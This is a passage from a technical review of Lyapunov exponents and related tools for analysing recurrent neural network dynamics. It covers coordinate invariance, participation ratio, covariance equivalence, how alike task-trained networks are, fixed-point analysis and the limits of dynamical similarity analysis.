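On a bounded attractor, the two outer matrices can stretch or shrink a change by at most a constant factor. A factor of 10,000 could alter a rate measured over 1,000 steps by 0.009 per step, but the effect on the rate shrinks to zero as t grows. The exponents are therefore the same in both descriptions.

A smooth change of variables is guaranteed to preserve the exponents only if its inverse is also smooth. The unit h_t = 0.5 h_{t−1} has an exponent of −0.69, but rewriting it in terms of y = h³ gives y_t = 0.125 y_{t−1}, which has an exponent of −2.08. The exponent changes because the cube root, which turns y back into h, has an infinite slope at zero, where the state settles.

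Because of this invariance, it doesn't matter whether we record each unit's summed input or its output, or how we mix the units before the analysis. We can also compare a network with a system that has no units, such as the Lorenz equations.

But the invariance also hides differences that matter to a linear readout. For example, a system might store two bits, a and b, each 1 or −1, as the state (a, b, 0). A linear readout with a threshold cannot compute from this state whether the bits are equal. The smooth change of coordinates (p, q, r) → (p, q, r + pq) leaves the exponents the same but turns the state into (a, b, ab), whose third coordinate is 1 if the bits are equal and −1 if they differ.

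Two systems can have equal spectra without being the same up to a change of coordinates. Linear units with weights of 0.5 and −0.5 both have an exponent of −0.69, and both decay to zero, but the unit with the negative weight changes sign at every step. A linear unit with a weight of 0.17 has about the same exponent, −1.8, as the tanh unit with stable states at ±0.96, but only the tanh unit can store a bit.

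### What the shape of activity leaves out

Neuroscientists more often describe activity by its covariance matrix C, whose entry C_ij measures how units i and j vary together. A common summary is the participation ratio,

(Σ_i C_ii)² / Σ_ij C_ij²,

which is a soft count of principal components. It is 1 if all the activity lies along one line, and N if the N units vary independently and equally.

Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, distinguish two meanings of dimension. The intrinsic dimension is the number of variables needed to locate a state within the set of states the network visits, and the embedding dimension is the number of linear dimensions over which that set spreads. For example, suppose 100 units fire one after another in a repeating cycle, without overlap. The position in the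 cycle determines the whole state, so the intrinsic dimension is 1, but the participation ratio, a measure of embedding dimension, is 99. If the cycle is stable and runs in continuous time, the Kaplan–Yorke dimension is also 1.

The participation ratio also depends on which variable we record. For random networks, Clark calculated different values from the units' inputs and outputs, although the attractor dimension is the same for both. The embedding dimension is still useful. Jazayeri and Ostojic propose that it reflects how the network processes the variables that its activity encodes, while the intrinsic dimension reflects the variables themselves. The example of the two stored bits fits this proposal, because spreading them over a third dimension made a new readout possible.

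Neither the participation ratio nor the full covariance matrix reveals whether a network is stable. Shen and Hu (2025), in *Covariance Spectrum in Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks*, proposed that a large random network has the same covariance matrix as a linear network with the same weights, driven by independent noise. They supported this with simulations of individual networks. Clark (2026), in *Linear equivalence of nonlinear recurrent neural networks*, then derived it. In the standard continuous-time model, the equivalent linear network follows

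dy/dt = −y + βVy + noise,

where y is the vector of the units' outputs and β is the average slope of φ in the nonlinear network. The noise imitates the part of each unit's output that does not follow linearly from its input.

The eigenvalues of βV fill a disk of radius gβ, so the linear network's largest exponent is gβ − 1, which is always negative because gβ stays below 1 however strong the coupling. For tanh units, gβ approaches 0.94 as the coupling grows, so the exponent approaches −0.06. The nonlinear network with the same covariance matrix is chaotic and needs no noise. In simulations with 10,000 units and g = 2.5, the covariances of individual pairs of units matched between the two networks, and the relative error shrinks roughly as 1/√N. Correlations among four or more different units would not do much more to distinguish the networks, because at leading order they are sums of products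 of the pairwise covariances.

The derivation requires independent random weights, so it does not cover trained networks. Still, it shows that we can't infer stability from covariances alone. Clark notes that researchers have used the eigenvalues of covariance matrices to interpret recordings from larval zebrafish and mouse cortex as noise-driven linear dynamics. Chaotic activity could produce the same pattern of eigenvalues. We can check whether a model network is chaotic by computing λ1, but a recording of spontaneous activity doesn't provide the Jacobians needed for that calculation.

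### How alike are networks trained on one task?

If every network that learned a task had the same dynamics, we could identify the computation by looking up the spectrum. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, tested how similar trained networks are. For each of three tasks, they trained 2,880 networks, covering four architectures, two activation functions, three sizes, four strengths of regularisation and 30 random seeds.

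They first compared pairs of networks by finding the linear transformation that best aligned their activity. With this measure, networks clustered by architecture and activation function. On one task, trained and untrained ReLU networks resembled each other more than either resembled trained tanh networks. The measure evidently depended more on the shape of the units' response than on what the networks had learned.

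The arrangement of fixed points varied much less. In one task, the networks had to remember the last pulse, 1 or −1, on each of three channels. They typically had eight stable fixed points at the corners of a distorted cube, one for each combination of remembered pulses, with saddle points between them. The researchers started each network 100 times near every fixed point, recorded where it ended up, and found similar maps of transitions across architectures. However, the comparison required equal numbers of fixed points, so they discarded the networks with an unusual number (less than 10% of the total), which may have had the most unusual solutions.

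In Maheswaranathan and colleagues' third task, networks had to add up one of two noisy signals, and all of them approximated a line of fixed points. At those points, ordinary networks had a single eigenvalue near 1, whereas LSTMs and other gated networks had many. An eigenvalue of size 1 at a fixed point corresponds to a Lyapunov exponent of zero, so the networks had very different numbers of exponents near zero there, even though they solved the task in essentially the same way. The study did not compute Lyapunov spectra, but this result suggests that the spectra could differ widely between such networks.

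Other experiments found more variety. In *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021), networks with identical hyperparameters reached qualitatively different solutions, which fell into a handful of types. In *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023), only some training runs produced networks that represent numbers by the phase of an oscillation. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) also reports several internal structures among networks trained on the same task with the same loss function.

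Huang, Singh and colleagues (*Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, 2024) asked what makes solutions more or less alike. They trained 3,400 tanh networks on four tasks, usually 50 per setting, and stopped training each network when its error fell below a fixed threshold. To compare behaviour outside the training conditions, they doubled the trial or delay length and measured how much the error varied between networks.

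| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| More complex task | more alike | less alike | more alike |
| Stronger reshaping by learning | more alike | less alike | less alike |
| More units | more alike | more alike | more alike |
| Low-rank or sparse weights favoured | more alike | more alike | more alike |

Huang and colleagues controlled the reshaping with the same parameter γ that Clark, Bordelon and colleagues used. The result makes sense because a network with a small γ keeps most of its random initial dynamics, which differ between seeds. A spectrum is therefore more likely to be typical of a task if the task is demanding and the network is large, though Huang and colleagues did not test this directly.

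Some of the agreement may come from the training method. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a procedure that trains networks one after another and penalises each for activity that can be linearly predicted from the activity of earlier networks. The resulting networks solved standard tasks without using fixed points or slow regions to hold information. They tended to hold it in patterns of activity that changed over time, and they sometimes did better than the usual solutions under unfamiliar conditions. Gradient descent may therefore tend to find fixed points even when the task does not require them.

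### Fixed points

Several other methods show more directly how a network computes. One is fixed-point analysis, which David Sussillo and Omri Barak described in 2013. It holds the input constant, uses an optimiser to search for states that barely change in one step, and computes the Jacobian at each. For the three-channel memory task, this comes close to explaining how the network works. Each stable point stores one combination of bits, and a pulse pushes the state past a saddle towards another combination. The exponents at any one stable point would not show how many memories the network stores or how it moves between them.

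At a fixed point, the exponents are the logarithms of the magnitudes of the Jacobian's eigenvalues, so fixed-point analysis gives both the exponents and the eigenvalues' angles, which the exponents leave out. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained networks to produce sine waves, they found a fixed point in the middle of each cycle, with a pair of eigenvalues whose angle roughly matched the required frequency. In continuous time, λ1 is zero for a stable cycle of any frequency, so it can't be used to identify the frequency.

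The spectrum adds information about behaviour away from fixed points and under changing input. Maheswaranathan and colleagues set the pulses and the noisy signals to zero for their analysis. Stability under a frozen input can be misleading, as in the random networks of Mato and colleagues, which were unstable at typical moments but not chaotic. The driven exponents describe the network's behaviour under the inputs it actually receives.

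### Dynamical similarity

Mitchell Ostrow and colleagues introduced dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) in 2023, and Huang and colleagues used it to compare dynamics. DSA expands each network's recorded activity into a longer vector, for example by including earlier time steps, and fits a matrix that predicts the next vector from the present one. For two networks with fitted matrices A and B, the distance is

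min ‖A − CBC⁻¹‖,

where C ranges over all rotations and reflections.

The aim is to detect whether two systems are the same apart from a relabelling of their states, which mathematicians call conjugacy. *Beyond DSA* (Godara, Tay and Mattar, 2026) shows that the DSA distance can give both false positives and false negatives. For example, two linear networks could have recurrent matrices with 0.9 and 0.5 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, except for a 10 above the diagonal in one of them. A linear change of coordinates turns one network into the other, and both have exponents of −0.105 and −0.69. But the DSA distance allows only for rotations, which don't change the overall size of a matrix, and the sizes here are 10.05 and 1.03. If these are the fitted matrices, the distance is at least 9. Rescaling the data to remove correlations between the variables would solve this linear case, but not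 nonlinear ones in general.

Even with perfect fits, DSA can also fail in the opposite way, giving a distance of zero for two systems with different exponents. For example, one system could double a number between 0 and 1 and keep only the fractional part, while the other triples it and does the same. If we describe the state by sine and cosine waves, doubling turns a wave with k cycles into one with 2k, so the waves form infinitely many endless chains, such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 3, 6, 12, 24. Tripling also forms infinitely many, such as 1, 3, 9, 27 and 2, 6, 18, 54. Matching the chains one to one aligns the two systems exactly, so an ideal DSA that used all the waves would give a distance of zero. Yet the exponents are ln 2 and ln 3, or 0.69 and 1.10, and no smooth change of coordinates could make them equal.

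So the spectrum can serve as a check on DSA. If two systems have different spectra, they are not smoothly equivalent, even if the DSA distance between them is small. Equal spectra don't settle whether they are equivalent. Godara and colleagues propose a replacement for DSA that searches only over alignments that come from an actual relabelling of states. It identified smoothly distorted copies of a simple chaotic map where DSA did not. But they had specified the family of distortions to search, which nobody would know for a trained network.

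### Decoding and intervention

A decoder tests what information a state contains. In *Delay Embedding Theory of Neural Sequence Models* (2024), models whose states allowed more accurate decoding also tended to predict noisy data better. This correlation does not establish that a model uses the information the decoder recovers. In the extended digit classifier, a decoder could recover information from the added units even though the output does not depend on them.

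The exponents can help explain what happens to a decoded state. When Lai and colleagues decoded almost-correct answers in looped models, the instability of the nearby saddle points explained why the models' states moved away from those answers.

To find out what a network uses, we have to change the network and watch its output. For example, silencing the added units of the digit classifier would show that they don't affect its output. Clark and colleagues ran a similar test on the networks that reproduced a macaque's muscle activity, removing one eigenvalue of the recurrent matrix at a time. The output got much worse when they removed eigenvalues that learning had moved out of the random disk, especially those corresponding to fast oscillations, but removing eigenvalues inside the disk had almost no effect.

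λ1 is useful for planning an intervention on the state. If it is −0.1, the effect of a small push typically falls to 1% of its size in about 46 steps, so we should look for changes in the output before then. If it is 0.1, a change of one part in a million reaches full size after about 140 steps. Beyond that point, almost any intervention alters the activity, and a different output doesn't show that the altered unit has a special role. Comparing the effect with that of equally small random changes would avoid this mistake.

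### Which claims can the exponents rule out?

For a network that runs without varying input and has a smooth update rule, the exponents exclude several claims about what it does:

| Claim | Excluded if |
|---|---|
| It keeps oscillating (continuous time) | λ1 is negative |
| It holds any value on a continuous scale indefinitely | λ1 is negative |
| It produces new information at a steady rate | no exponent is positive |
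| It is another network in different smooth coordinates | the spectra of corresponding attractors differ |

In continuous time, a negative λ1 rules out a lasting oscillation, because such an oscillation has a zero exponent. Vogt and colleagues state as a general rule that a network with only negative exponents converges to a fixed point. In discrete time, however, it may also settle into a cycle, as the one-unit network with a recurrent weight of −2 does, so a negative λ1 rules out only lasting motion that never repeats.

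If λ1 is negative, two nearby values on a line of states would converge until they were indistinguishable. A network can still approximate a continuous scale by rounding each value to one of many closely spaced stable states, each with strongly negative exponents.

The third exclusion follows from Ruelle's inequality and depends on the update being smooth. It does not cover a network that generates text by feeding its most probable word back in as input, because a small change in the network's state can abruptly change which word is chosen.

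All of these tests require exponents that differ from zero, or from each other, by more than the calculation error. They also apply only to the attractor whose exponents were computed. The same network can settle into a silent fixed point with a λ1 of −0.5 from some starting states and into a stable oscillation from others.
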